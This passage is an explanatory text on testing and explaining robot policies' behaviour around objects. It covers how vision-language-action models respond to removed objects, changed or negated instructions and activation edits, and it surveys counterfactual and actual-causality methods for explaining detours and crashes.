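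Suppose two glasses stand side by side and together make 30% of the paths unacceptable. If the researcher removes only one glass, the other still blocks most of the same paths, so the share of acceptable paths rises by perhaps 2 percentage points. Removing both raises it by 30 points. Someone who tested the glasses one at a time would conclude that neither matters much. To avoid this mistake, the researcher should also remove all the objects of one kind together.

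### Removing objects from a larger policy's scene

The same method works on vision-language-action models, and a researcher can leave an object out of a simulated scene. Most recent experiments of this kind test which object the robot picks up rather than which ones it avoids, so the arm usually moves toward the objects in them.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The models had learned to handle one object in each scene. The researchers kept the scenes but asked for an object that had only been part of the background in training. They ran 15 of these tasks 50 times each. Then they removed the object the models had learned to handle and repeated the instructions.

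| Policy | Touched the requested object, familiar object present | Touched it, familiar object removed | Completed the task, familiar object present | Completed it, familiar object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

On average, removing the familiar object raised language grounding, the share of runs in which the gripper touched the requested object, from 39.0% to 64.4%. It also doubled the rate of completed tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain these results. All three policies improved, and with 750 runs in each condition, the rise for π0.5 is about 12 standard errors if the runs are independent.

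Fang and colleagues conclude that the familiar object draws the policy towards it. That interpretation is less certain, because removing the object also makes the table less crowded and may clear the way to the requested object. They could separate these explanations by removing a different object of similar size instead. If that hardly helped, the case for attraction would be much stronger. Attraction isn't the whole problem, because OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in less than a third of runs even after the familiar one was removed.

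### Changing the instruction

For a policy that takes written instructions, the equation from the previous section needs another input:

$$Z_\theta := \pi(Z_I, L, N_\theta),$$

where $L$ is the instruction. We can now intervene on $L$ and leave the scene alone. The simplest intervention is to delete the instruction. Fang and colleagues did this with the three policies, as did Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, with a partly different set. Both tested π0.5 on the same four groups of LIBERO tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which it completed the task.

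| Task group | Fang and colleagues, normal instruction | Same study, no instruction | Grant and colleagues, normal instruction | Same study, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 68.2% | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| Object | 98.2% | 56.6% | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 10.2% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| Long | 92.4% | 71.6% | 86.4% | 56.6% |

The studies disagree on the numbers but rank the task groups in the same order. One difference between them is that Grant and colleagues started every run of a task from the same layout. Instructions matter most in the Goal group, where every task takes place in the same scene and only the instruction identifies the task. In the other groups, the scene is often enough to identify it. No single number can therefore describe how much even one policy relies on instructions, because the effect of deleting the instruction depends on how much the scene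 already reveals.

A deleted instruction is also an unusual input, which a policy may handle badly for reasons unrelated to the instruction's meaning. A better test is to ask for something else that the robot could do in the same scene. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reported such a test on two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The researchers changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. "Pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" became "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", with the ketchup still on the table.

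In simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs, depending on the policy, and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. A real arm controlled by π0.5 went for the original object 80.8% of the time and the requested one 10.8%. With GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

Fang and colleagues found the same habit on a real arm with three identical cups in a row. They had fine-tuned π0.5 on twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups. The policy took the middle cup in 8 of 10 runs when they asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when they asked for the right one. In another scene, the policy had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for only the apple, it often added the banana.

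Language still affects these policies, though. Jiang and colleagues also gave them nonsense instructions and measured how often they completed the original task. Replacing the nouns at random could turn "pick up the butter and place it in the basket" into "pick up the volcano and place it in the sandwich". This lowered π0.5's success rate in the Object group only from 98.2% to 96.6%, but replacing the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence lowered it to 64.9%. In the Goal group, success fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and to 11.7% with random sentences.

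The figure for random nouns in the Object group probably understates how much the instruction affects the policy. The program replaced only words on a fixed list of 45 object names, which omits ketchup, milk, soup, juice and dressing. Under the procedure Jiang and colleagues describe, the instructions for five of the ten tasks would have kept the name of the object to pick up and lost only the word "basket". The test in which they asked for a different visible object doesn't have this problem, so it is the better evidence.

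### Telling the robot not to do something

Among other instructions, Grant and colleagues tried a negation, such as "don't pick up X". π0.5 completed the task it was told not to do in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%), compared with 86.7% of runs with the normal instruction.

The higher figure doesn't suggest that forbidding a task encourages the robot to do it. If the researchers also ran the normal instruction 30 times, the difference is three runs, which could easily be due to chance. But 30 runs are enough to rule out that the robot reliably obeys the prohibition, since the 95% interval for completing the forbidden task is about 83% to 99%.

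The runs with no instruction help to explain this result. With an empty instruction, π0.5 completed at most 56.6% of the tasks in any group in the runs tabulated above, and at most 62% in a smaller batch from the same study. A prohibition contains the name of the task, and it seems that these words still helped the policy carry out the task, despite the "do not". The comparison is rough, because the negation test was much smaller and may have used a different mix of tasks. We might expect this result if every instruction in the training data came with a demonstration of someone carrying it out, because the policy would have had no examples of what to do after "do not".

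A policy can also appear to obey a prohibition because it can't handle the sentence. SmolVLA, a smaller model, completed 89.2% of the Object tasks with the normal instruction and none of 500 runs with an empty one. It also failed in all 12 runs with an empty, one-word or irrelevant instruction. If it failed for the same reason when told not to pick up the ketchup, it would get a perfect score for obedience. A fair test therefore gives the robot another task, such as "put the spoon in the drawer without touching the glass", and counts a run as obedient only if the spoon ends up in the drawer.

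### Information that a policy encodes but does not act on

Jiang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the instruction gets lost inside the network. These simple models predicted the requested object from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. The researchers asked for each of six objects in each of ten simulated scenes, recorded the activations at the words of the instruction, and trained probes on some of these 60 cases. On the cases left out of training, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, even though the two policies usually picked up a different object.

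Grant and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish kinds of instruction, such as normal, empty and negated ones. In the later layers of every language-capable model they tested, the probes were right more than 99% of the time.

These two results rule out one explanation of the failures, that the words never get into the network. They don't prove that a policy understands the instruction in any strong sense. The probes used by Jiang and colleagues read the activations at the instruction's own words, and the sentences differed only in the name of the object. A network with billions of parameters would be unlikely to erase that name completely. A probe could likewise recognize a negated instruction from the word "not", even if the network didn't represent what the word implies for the arm.

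Jiang and colleagues then estimated how much the instruction contributes to the part of the network that generates movements by comparing the sizes of the signals that reach it from the instruction, the images and the robot's own position. For π0.5, the instruction's share was about 26% to 28% on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real arm, smaller than the shares of the dominant inputs. These shares don't measure how much each input affects the robot's behaviour, because a small signal can determine which of two movements the robot makes, while a large one can make no difference. The researchers say that their findings do not establish a causal mechanism for the failure.

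To show that internal information steers the arm, a researcher has to change that information and watch the arm. Grant and colleagues did this with π0.5 on a real robot. They recorded activations from the part of the network that generates movement during one task, such as stacking blocks, and copied them in while the instruction called for another, such as putting a soft toy in a bowl. The robot stacked blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they copied activations in the opposite direction, it switched to the copied task in 18 of 26 runs. It did the wrong task in none of 49 runs without copying, and in 1 of 48 runs with random changes of the same size to the activations.

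Researchers also gave the models no instruction and edited the activations at the positions where it normally goes. In four of the five vision-language-action models, the edit for the correct task restored the robot's choice of goal, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. So information about the goal can steer these policies if it is strong enough. In ordinary runs with an unfamiliar request, the scene usually affects the robot's behaviour more than the request does.

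### Testing a spoken prohibition

None of these experiments measured how far a robot stays from an object when someone asks it to avoid that object. They tested picking things up, so applying their results to "keep away from the glass" is an extrapolation. Still, they give an owner good reason to test the instruction before relying on it, and the test is not difficult.

She needs four conditions, because the glass and the sentence can each change the robot's path on its own. Suppose she marks a spot on the table and records the robot's closest distance to it, averaged over many runs. The numbers are invented.

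| | No prohibition | "Keep away from the glass" |
|---|---|---|
| Spot empty | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| Glass on the spot | 9 cm | 10 cm |

The last cell alone doesn't show her how much the prohibition matters, because the robot stayed 10 cm away from the glass with the prohibition and 9 cm away without it. The effect of the glass is $9 - 4 = 5$ cm without the prohibition and $10 - 4 = 6$ cm with it, so the prohibition adds 1 cm to the avoidance. The robot had already learned the other 5 cm from the demonstrations.

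Suppose instead that the sentence moved the path from 4 cm to 9 cm with the spot empty, and from 9 cm to 14 cm with the glass there. The glass would still add only 5 cm, with or without the sentence. The robot would be taking a wider path whenever it received an unusual sentence, whether or not there was a glass to avoid. The owner can check this by trying "keep away from the kettle" with no kettle on the table.

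The most informative object to forbid is one that the robot normally ignores. The kitchen robot goes straight over spoons, so if it detours around them after the tester says "keep away from the spoons", but not after "keep away from the kettle", the words have changed what it avoids. The tester should also run the robot with the spoon and the glass on the table together and name only one, because the policies in the experiments above had the most trouble when the words conflicted with the familiar behaviour.

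A method that makes policies follow instructions more closely won't necessarily help with prohibitions. Fang and colleagues calculate the movement that a policy would make with the instruction, $a_{cond}$, and the movement it would make from the images alone, $a_{uncond}$, and exaggerate the difference:

$$a = a_{uncond} + \omega\,(a_{cond} - a_{uncond}).$$

With $\omega = 1.5$ and a separate network for the images-only movement, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of runs instead of 30.8%, averaged over four groups of unfamiliar requests. But the formula amplifies any effect the words have, including a wrong one. For example, if the arm would move 6 cm towards a mug with no instruction, and 8 cm after "don't pick up the mug" because the word "mug" draws it there, the formula moves it $6 + 1.5 \times 2 = 9$ cm, even closer to the mug. An owner who uses this kind of method should repeat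 the four-condition test with the method switched on.

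## Answering "what if" questions about a single run

An owner often wants to know about one run rather than an average over many. For example, if the robot swung wide of a glass last night, she may wonder whether it would have gone straight if the glass had been in the cupboard. Knowing how a glass affects the robot's path on average isn't enough to answer that.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a procedure for such questions. We infer the noise in that run from what happened, change the variable we are asking about, and use the model to predict the outcome with the same noise.

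Let $M$ be the robot's closest distance in centimetres to a marked spot on the table, and let $G$ be 1 if a glass stands on the spot and 0 if the spot is empty. In the invented four-condition test above, the distance without any prohibition averaged 4 cm for the empty spot and 9 cm for the glass. A simple model of this is

$$M := 4 + 5G + N_M,$$

where $N_M$ averages zero and stands for everything else that affected the path, such as glare from the window. Suppose that last night the glass was on the spot and the robot passed it at 12 cm.

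1. Infer the noise. Since $12 = 4 + 5 + N_M$, the noise was 3.
2. Make the change, $do(G := 0)$.
3. Predict. With the same noise, $M = 4 + 0 + 3 = 7$.

Without the glass, the robot would have passed 7 cm from the spot, rather than the 4 cm we would expect in an average run. If the owner counts anything above 6 cm as a detour, the robot would have made one anyway.

Angelov and colleagues define counterfactuals the same way in their tabletop model. They replace the noise distribution $P_N$ with its distribution given the observations, $P_{N \mid X=x}$, and then apply the intervention. The "$X=x$" in their formulas denotes this conditioning on the observations.

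The answer depends on how the noise enters the equation. Suppose the true model is $M := (4 + 5G)\,K$, where $K$ averages 1. The average distances are still 4 cm without the glass and 9 cm with it, but last night $K$ was 12/9, so the robot would have passed the empty spot at 5.3 cm, which isn't a detour. More runs could distinguish the two models, because in the second one the distances would vary more than twice as much with the glass there as without it.

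Other differences between models never show up in separate runs. Suppose the noise $N_M$ is equally likely to be 3 or −3 and shifts the path in opposite directions in the two situations, so that $M = 9 + N_M$ with the glass and $M = 4 - N_M$ without it. Every average and spread is the same as in the first model, but the answer for last night is 1 cm instead of 7 cm. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the glass, so to choose between these models the researcher must know how the noise works or be able to replay it.

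### When a rerun is enough

Researchers can replay runs of many learned policies. Suppose the policy always outputs the same movement for the same input, the arm moves exactly as commanded, and the log records everything that determined the inputs, including the arm's starting position, the objects and the lighting. Then the researcher has no noise to infer, and can find out what the policy would have done without the glass by removing it from the logged scene and running the policy again.

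To answer a "what if" question about a single run, the researcher needs a simulator or the real table. Editing the logged camera images isn't enough, since a new path changes what the camera sees.

If something in the run was random, she has to recover the value it took. To recover camera noise, she can render the logged scene without noise and subtract that render from the recorded image. She can then add the difference to the image of the altered scene. This is reasonable for a smudge on the lens but wrong for a reflection in the glass, which would have disappeared with the glass. To recover randomness in the physics, she can compare the commanded movements with the recorded ones. If the gripper slipped by 2 mm, she can make it slip by 2 mm again, though it might have slipped more or less on a different path.

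Some policies also use random numbers to choose each movement. If the log includes those numbers, the researcher can reuse them. If it doesn't, she can run the policy on last night's table 1,000 times with different random numbers and keep the runs that match last night's path to within a centimetre. Suppose 200 match. She reruns those with the same random numbers but without the glass, and 150 go straight. The probability that the robot would have gone straight last night is then about 75%. If she had rerun all 1,000 without the glass, 900 might have gone straight, but that 90% would be the probability for a typical run on that table, not for last night's run.

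### Necessary and sufficient explanations

With several objects on the table, there are many changes to try, and removing the objects one at a time can miss the causes, as with the two glasses that blocked the same paths. The theory of actual causality handles such cases. It concerns the causes of a particular past event, whereas most causal modelling uses statistics from many events to predict new ones.

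Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles, in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues extended the work in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (October 2026). Their model of a crash has one variable per obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is in its original place and 0 if they remove it. The shape of the track stays fixed. The outcome $O$ is 1 if the altered scene ends in the same failure as the original and 0 otherwise.

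"The same failure" means a crash into the same obstacle. Elimelech and colleagues give an example in which they removed one obstacle from a track and the car still crashed, but at a different place. Counting both crashes as the same failure would have produced an explanation of a crash that never happened in the original run. Their explanations can include only obstacles that the car observed before the crash, since the others can't have affected its steering.

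Let $\vec u_0$ be the empty track and $\vec u_1$ the original scene. A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles $\vec V_{suf}$ that reproduces the crash when everything else is gone,

$$(M_s, \vec u_0) \models [\vec V_{suf} \leftarrow 1]\,(O = 1),$$

where no smaller set within it would do. The formula means that in the causal model $M_s$ of this scene, starting from the empty track, putting these obstacles back makes $O$ equal to 1. A *necessary explanation* is a set $\vec V_{nec}$ whose removal from the original scene stops the crash,

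$$(M_s, \vec u_1) \models [\vec V_{nec} \leftarrow 0]\,(O = 0),$$

again where no smaller set within it would do. An engineer who wants to reproduce a crash needs a sufficient explanation, and one who wants to prevent it needs a necessary one. Preventing it only means that this crash no longer happens, and the car may still hit something else.

To apply these definitions to a detour, we replace the crash with the detour and decide which detours count as the same. Suppose a glass stands on the straight path between the two corners of the kitchen table, with a teapot to its right. The researcher reruns the policy with both objects on the table, with only the glass, with only the teapot, and with neither.

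| On the table | Robot's path |
|---|---|
| Glass and teapot (original) | Left of the glass |
| Glass only | Right of the glass |
| Teapot only | Straight |
| Neither | Straight |

If the owner asks why the robot went left, the sufficient explanation is the glass and the teapot together. Each is also a necessary explanation on its own, because removing either one stops the robot from going left. If she asks why it didn't go straight, the glass alone is both sufficient and necessary, and the teapot is not part of the explanation.

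A model with only one on/off variable per object can't show which of two possible causes took effect. In an example from Elimelech and colleagues, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy's rock is the cause, but the two children are interchangeable in a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke. Similarly, if the robot swerves for a glass but would have swerved the same way for a jug behind it, the necessary explanation is the glass and the jug together. Separating them requires variables for what the robot saw and when. Elimelech and colleagues note that a model with the order of events would be more accurate but would take much more computation to search.

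### Checking a worked example

In an example from Yaacov and colleagues, a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 from the original scene doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, even though these two obstacles alone wouldn't cause the crash. Removing 6 also prevents the crash, but only because 6 is the obstacle the car hits.

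We can check this for consistency. Suppose {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} are the only sufficient explanations, and adding obstacles can never prevent this crash. Then the crash happens exactly when 5 and 6 are both present along with at least one of 1 and 3:

$$O = V_5 \times V_6 \times \max(V_1, V_3).$$

Removing 5 alone would make $O$ equal to 0, so {5} should also be a necessary explanation, and an easier repair than moving two obstacles. The researchers mention {1, 3} and the trivial {6}, but not {5}. They may simply have left it out, or one of the two assumptions may be false for this car.

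The second assumption could fail if an extra obstacle near the start pushed the car onto a different line, so that it never reached the dangerous gap. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in which the assumption must have failed. The only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}, meaning that these three obstacles would cause the crash by themselves, yet removing obstacle 0 alone, or obstacle 5 alone, also prevents it. With 0 gone, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 are still on the track, so one or more of the other remaining obstacles must be preventing the crash.

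If adding obstacles could never prevent a crash, we could derive every necessary explanation from a complete list of sufficient ones. The necessary explanations would be the minimal sets that contain at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation. In the example with obstacle 6, these are {5}, {6} and {1, 3}. With a real controller, an extra obstacle may prevent a crash, so the researcher has to test the removals separately.

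Suppose removing two glasses straightens the robot's path. If the owner also puts away a plate, the detour may come back, because the explanation applies only when everything except the glasses is still in place. Similarly, a sufficient explanation guarantees the detour only when the objects in it are the only ones on the table.

### Responsibility and the search for an explanation

The *degree of responsibility* of an obstacle is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does. Responsibility in this sense doesn't imply blame. Under the two assumptions above, obstacle 5 has responsibility 1, while obstacles 1 and 3 each have responsibility ½, because removing either one changes the outcome only if the other is removed too.

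Calculating this exactly requires trying a huge number of removals, so Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues estimate it and use the estimates to guide their search for a necessary explanation:

1. Run the original scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that someone could move.
2. Remove random sets of these obstacles, 50 sets in the main experiments, and simulate each altered scene.
3. Keep the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller set that also worked.
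4. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it, or 0 if there is none.
5. Rank the obstacles by score. Remove the top one from the original scene, then the top two, and so on until the outcome changes.
6. Look for a smaller set among the removed obstacles that also changes the outcome.

Suppose the formula for $O$ above applies to a track with six obstacles, where 5 and 6 are impossible to move, and the random sets are {3}, {2, 4} and {1, 3, 4}. Only removing the last set prevents the crash, so obstacles 1, 3 and 4 score ⅓ and obstacle 2 scores 0. In step 5, the program removes obstacle 1, and the car still crashes. It then removes 1 and 3, which prevents the crash. Removing either one alone doesn't work, so the answer is {1, 3}. This is correct even though the scores were wrong (the true responsibilities are ½ for 1 and 3 and 0 for 4),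 because the scores affect only the order in which the program tries the obstacles. Poor scores make the search slower.

The search always finds an answer if removing every movable obstacle prevents the crash. In the experiments, the researchers kept the obstacle that the car hit in place, to rule out the trivial answer of removing it. The search can then fail, because the car might hit that obstacle even if it were the only one on the track.

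They compared the guided search with an exhaustive search, which tries single obstacles, then pairs, and so on until a set works. On a short, wide, winding track with 15 obstacles, the guided search needed 93 simulation runs and the exhaustive search 224. On a curved road with 19 obstacles in the more realistic simulator MetaDrive, the guided search needed 324 runs and the exhaustive search 340, a difference of only 5%. The guided search needed fewer runs in all 75 settings, but exhaustive search is quick when a small set is enough. With 14 movable obstacles, for example, there are only 105 single obstacles and pairs to try.

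Trying every combination of objects may be the better choice for a kitchen table. When Elimelech and colleagues searched for sufficient explanations with six obstacles, the exhaustive search took a median of 64 runs, which is every possible combination. The guided search took 137, because it used 100 runs to estimate responsibility. With 15 obstacles and 200 runs for the estimates, the guided search took 399 runs and the exhaustive search took 1,152. Skipping the last step of the guided search reduced its total to about 207 runs, but the median explanation then contained 7.5 obstacles instead of 3.

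On/off variables also produce many ties. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash whose sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}, so all five have responsibility 1. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues therefore let obstacles move as well as disappear. They define responsibility as $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the size of the smallest change to the scene that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. Their estimates were 0.90 for obstacle 8, 0.66 for 9 and 0.55 for 7, but only 0.38 for 5 and 0.36 for 0.

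The distance $d$ would probably interest an owner more than the score. Suppose the robot would have gone straight if the glass had been 3 cm further away, or if the jug had been 40 cm further away. The glass then scores 0.97 and the jug 0.71 if $d$ is in metres, or 0.25 and 0.02 if it is in centimetres. The ranking is the same, but the scores mean little without the unit, whereas the owner can use the distance directly by moving the glass 3 cm.

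Knowing which objects matter also makes it easier to find such a small change. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues used a third of their simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to shift only the obstacles in those explanations. On the 15-obstacle track above, with 400 runs in total, the closest scene without the crash was an average distance of 0.15 from the original, compared with 0.31 when obstacles were shifted at random with the same number of runs.

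### "Why not go straight over?"

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, answer such questions for agents that learn from rewards. A trained agent's estimates of future reward combine every reward and penalty into one number, which doesn't show whether a route scores badly because it is long or because it passes something dangerous. So the researchers train additional models alongside the agent, called influence predictors, one for each source of reward or penalty. The predictor for source $c$ learns

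$$U_c(s_t, a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $r^c_{t+1}$ is the reward or penalty from that source, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes distant sources count for less.

When a user asks "Why not go up?", the program simulates the path the agent would take. It then simulates a second path by forcing the agent to go up and letting the policy continue from there. It averages each predictor over each path separately, and the explanation mentions the sources whose averages differ.

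If the kitchen table is a grid, with a penalty of 1 for hitting the glass and $\gamma = 0.5$, the influence of the glass is 1 for a square next to it, 0.5 two steps away, 0.25 three steps away, and so on. A straight path past the glass might cross squares at distances 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3, with an average influence of 0.5. A detour at distances 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 averages 0.15. The program's explanation would be that the straight path crosses squares that the glass influences more.

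Averaging the influence along the path can mislead, though. If the robot went straight past the glass and then wandered in a far corner, the wandering would lower the average even though the robot had come just as close to the glass. For an object the robot must not hit, the highest influence along the path would be a better measure.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested these explanations on 81 people, who watched an agent in a small grid and predicted whether it would go up or down. Of those who read the explanations, 85.7% got both scored predictions right, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation. The figure was 63.2% for people shown a map of expected rewards and 66.7% for people shown a comparison of the two paths' average values. The improvement over no explanation was statistically significant, but the improvements over the other two kinds of explanation were not.

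The influence predictors are separate from the policy, so their predictions may not match what the agent does. When the researchers used the predictors to guess the agent's next action, the guesses were right 72% or 76% of the time, depending on how the predictors were combined. When at least one source had a strong influence, this rose to 83%. The method also needs a simulator, or a learned model of the environment, to generate the path that the agent didn't take.

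A policy trained by copying demonstrations has no rewards to separate in this way. But the researcher can answer the question with a necessary explanation instead, if every departure from the straight path counts as the same outcome. The owner then learns what prevented the path she expected, for example that the arm would have gone straight over if two particular glasses had been gone. The researcher can also move the arm some way along the straight line and let the policy take over from there. If the arm turns away again, the detour doesn't depend only on a choice made at the start.

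### Which path would have been acceptable

The owner may instead want to keep the table as it was and ask which path she would have accepted. The program can suggest one by using the classifier from the tabletop experiment to move the path's control point in small steps towards higher predicted validity. Angelov and colleagues allowed 30 steps and used scenes with objects that hadn't appeared in training. The corrected path was valid in 75% of cases for the careful user, 95% for the normal user and 100% for the aggressive user.

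We can learn little from the 100%, because that user's classifier accepted every random path in the earlier test, leaving hardly anything to correct. The careful user is the hardest case, probably because steering away from one object often takes the path close to another. The sample may also have been small. If each of the 20 test scenes provided one path, 75% is 15 out of 20, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%.

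Suppose a glass stands at (50, 50), in the middle of the table, and the user wants 10 cm of clearance. The control point has a weight of one half at the curve's midpoint, so it has to move about 20 cm, from (50, 50) to roughly (36, 64), to shift the midpoint by 10 cm. If the initial path runs exactly over the centre of the glass, going left and going right may be equally good. The slope can then be zero, in which case the control point doesn't move. Starting with a path slightly to one side avoids this.

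These steps lead towards whatever the classifier accepts, including paths it accepts by mistake. A success rate is therefore much more convincing if a person, rather than the classifier, judges the corrected paths.

### What the robot would do for someone else

If the robot chooses its paths with this classifier, the researcher can change the user simply by switching to another user's classifier and correcting the same path again. In one scene from Angelov and colleagues, the careful user's path moves away from both a cup and a bowl, while the normal user's path moves away only from the cup. This method works only for users who have given demonstrations.

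In *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières (2026) let a user write down her preferences instead. She writes them in a form of temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to ordinary logic. For the kitchen robot, □¬*near-glass* would mean "never be near a glass". The program then trains new policies that satisfy the preference while changing the original policy as little as possible.

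It does this by keeping separate scores. One score adds 1 for each action the policy takes that matches what the original would have done in that state, and subtracts 5 for each action that doesn't. Another adds 1 if the policy reaches something the user wants to happen eventually, or subtracts 1 if it breaks an "always" rule.

Suppose the original path has 10 actions and never reaches a treasure that the user wants. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, it scores 10 for similarity and 0 for the treasure. A 12-action path that reaches the treasure with 4 changes scores $8 - 20 = -12$ for similarity and 1 for the treasure. Neither path is better on both scores, so the program keeps both. Another 12-action path reaches the treasure with 6 changes and scores $6 - 30 = -24$ and 1. The program drops it because the path with 4 changes is closer to the original and satisfies the preference equally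 well. The user doesn't have to decide in advance how much the treasure matters to her, and she can compare the remaining policies by looking at the actions that differ.

Lequen and colleagues tried this on small grids with cliffs. On one map, the original policy took the shortest route along the cliff edge. The user wanted to get the treasure and to stay at least one square away from the cliffs. The program returned four policies: the original, one for each wish, and one for both. On another map, the treasure lay beside a cliff, so no policy could satisfy both wishes, and the program returned only three.

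They also simulated a waiter who serves and clears two tables. The original policy took 27 steps and let both tables be dirty at the same time. When the user asked that this never happen, the new policy finished two steps sooner. The original policy was therefore inefficient, which a user might not have noticed without the comparison.

The method assumes that each action always has the same result. It also needs the original policy's choice in every state, because a recording of one path doesn't show what the robot should do after leaving it. The grids had at most 130 states and the restaurant 576, far fewer than a robot with a camera encounters. Since the original reward is unknown, the program can only reward imitation of the original actions, which may not preserve their purpose.

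The new policies show what a robot could do for a different user if someone retrained it. If that user started the existing robot in the kitchen without retraining it, it would take the same path as before, unless the policy's inputs include something about the user.

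## Telling a forbidden object from a costly one

A robot that goes around a glass might do so however long the detour is, or only when the detour is short. The experiments described so far don't distinguish these cases, because they show only that the glass changes the robot's path, which is true in both.

### Making the detour longer

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every extra 10 cm it travels and 5 points for passing close to a glass. If going round the glass adds 30 cm, the robot loses only 3 points by going round, so it does, as would a robot with a strict ban on passing close to glasses. If going round adds 80 cm, the first robot would lose 8 points, so it passes close to the glass, while the robot with the ban still goes round.

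To test this, the tester can lengthen the detour until the robot passes the glass or the table has no room for a longer one. She could stand a row of boxes across the table with one gap, and put the glass in the gap with just enough room for the arm to get past. The robot can squeeze past the glass or go round the end of the row, and each box she adds lengthens the detour. She should also run each length with the gap empty. If the robot still goes round, it is avoiding the boxes or the narrow gap rather than the glass.

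If the robot takes the detour when it adds 40 cm but goes through the gap when the detour adds 60 cm, the penalty for passing the glass is between 4 and 6 points. If it still takes the detour at 80 cm, and the table allows nothing longer, the tester can't tell whether the penalty is more than 8 points or the glass is forbidden. She can therefore call an object forbidden only within the range tested. She also needs several runs at each length, because even if the robot takes the detour in all of 20 runs, the true rate of going through the gap could still be as high as 14%.

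A policy that copies demonstrations doesn't add up points, so "a penalty of 5" only summarises where its behaviour switches. It may not switch at one exact point, and the robot may do something else, such as stopping in front of the boxes. The tester should record a stop separately, because a robot that is stuck looks much like one whose policy rules out passing the boxes.

The same reasoning applies to the person who gave the demonstrations. If she always takes the route with the lower total penalty, and none of her detours adds more than 3, she would have made the same detours whether passing the glass carried a penalty of 4, a penalty of 50 or a strict ban. No number of demonstrations with only short detours can therefore show whether the glass is forbidden or merely penalized. When the detour is 80 cm, what a policy trained on them does depends on the network and its training rather than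 on her wishes. The policy might avoid the glass however long the detour, even though the glass's owner would have let the arm squeeze past.

### Fitting a keep-out distance

The word "close" doesn't specify how near the robot may come, so that distance is also unknown. In the 2020 version of their work, Angelov and colleagues fit such distances to demonstrations. Instead of the tabletop task, they used a two-dimensional simulation in which three participants moved a drill across a workbench with two objects on it.

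The researchers chose the form of the rule in advance. If $d_{ik}$ is the distance from the $i$-th point on a path to object $k$, the penalty for that point is

$$f(p_i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } d_{ik} \le T_{min}, \\ d_{ik} & \text{if } T_{min} < d_{ik} \le T_{min} + T_k, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A valid path may not come within $T_{min}$ of any object, and it incurs a penalty in the ring of width $T_k$ around that zone. Its penalties must add up to less than a limit, $F_{max}$, which the researchers also choose. A constraint solver then looks for radii that agree with the participant's valid and invalid paths, once minimizing the sum of $T_{min}$ and the ring widths and once maximizing it.

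| Participant | Radius of strict ban (pixels) | Outer edge of ring, object 1 | Outer edge of ring, object 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 to 59 | 37 to 135 | 37 to 159 |
| 2 | 37 to 45 | 38 to 145 | 38 to 145 |
| 3 | 48 to 52 | 49 to 152 | 49 to 152 |

For the first participant and the second object, the zone in which the rule applies any penalty ends between 37 and 159 pixels from the object. The demonstrations don't locate the boundary more precisely than that. The range isn't a confidence interval, so 98 pixels is no more likely than 40 just because it lies in the middle. The drill doesn't have to stay 159 pixels away, since most of the zone is penalized but not forbidden. The strict ban ends between 36 and 59 pixels from the object.

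Even within that smaller range, the size of the ban can still determine whether a robot can pass between two objects. Suppose the objects are 100 pixels apart, so a path midway between them passes 50 pixels from each. The robot can take that path if the ban extends 36 pixels from each object, but not if it extends 59.

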